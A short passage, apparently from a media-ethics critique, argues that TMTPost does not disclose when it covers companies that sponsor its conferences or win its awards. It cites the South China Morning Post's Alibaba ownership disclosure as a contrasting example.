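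TMTPost also does not appear to have replied publicly to this concern. Its website links to a "self-discipline convention" (自律公约), but Chinese internet companies generally use that name for broad pledges about lawful and truthful content, so it may not cover event partners. A short disclosure would help whenever TMTPost writes about a company that has sponsored one of its conferences or won one of its awards. The South China Morning Post, for example, discloses in its June article on Chinese AI companies that Alibaba owns the newspaper.
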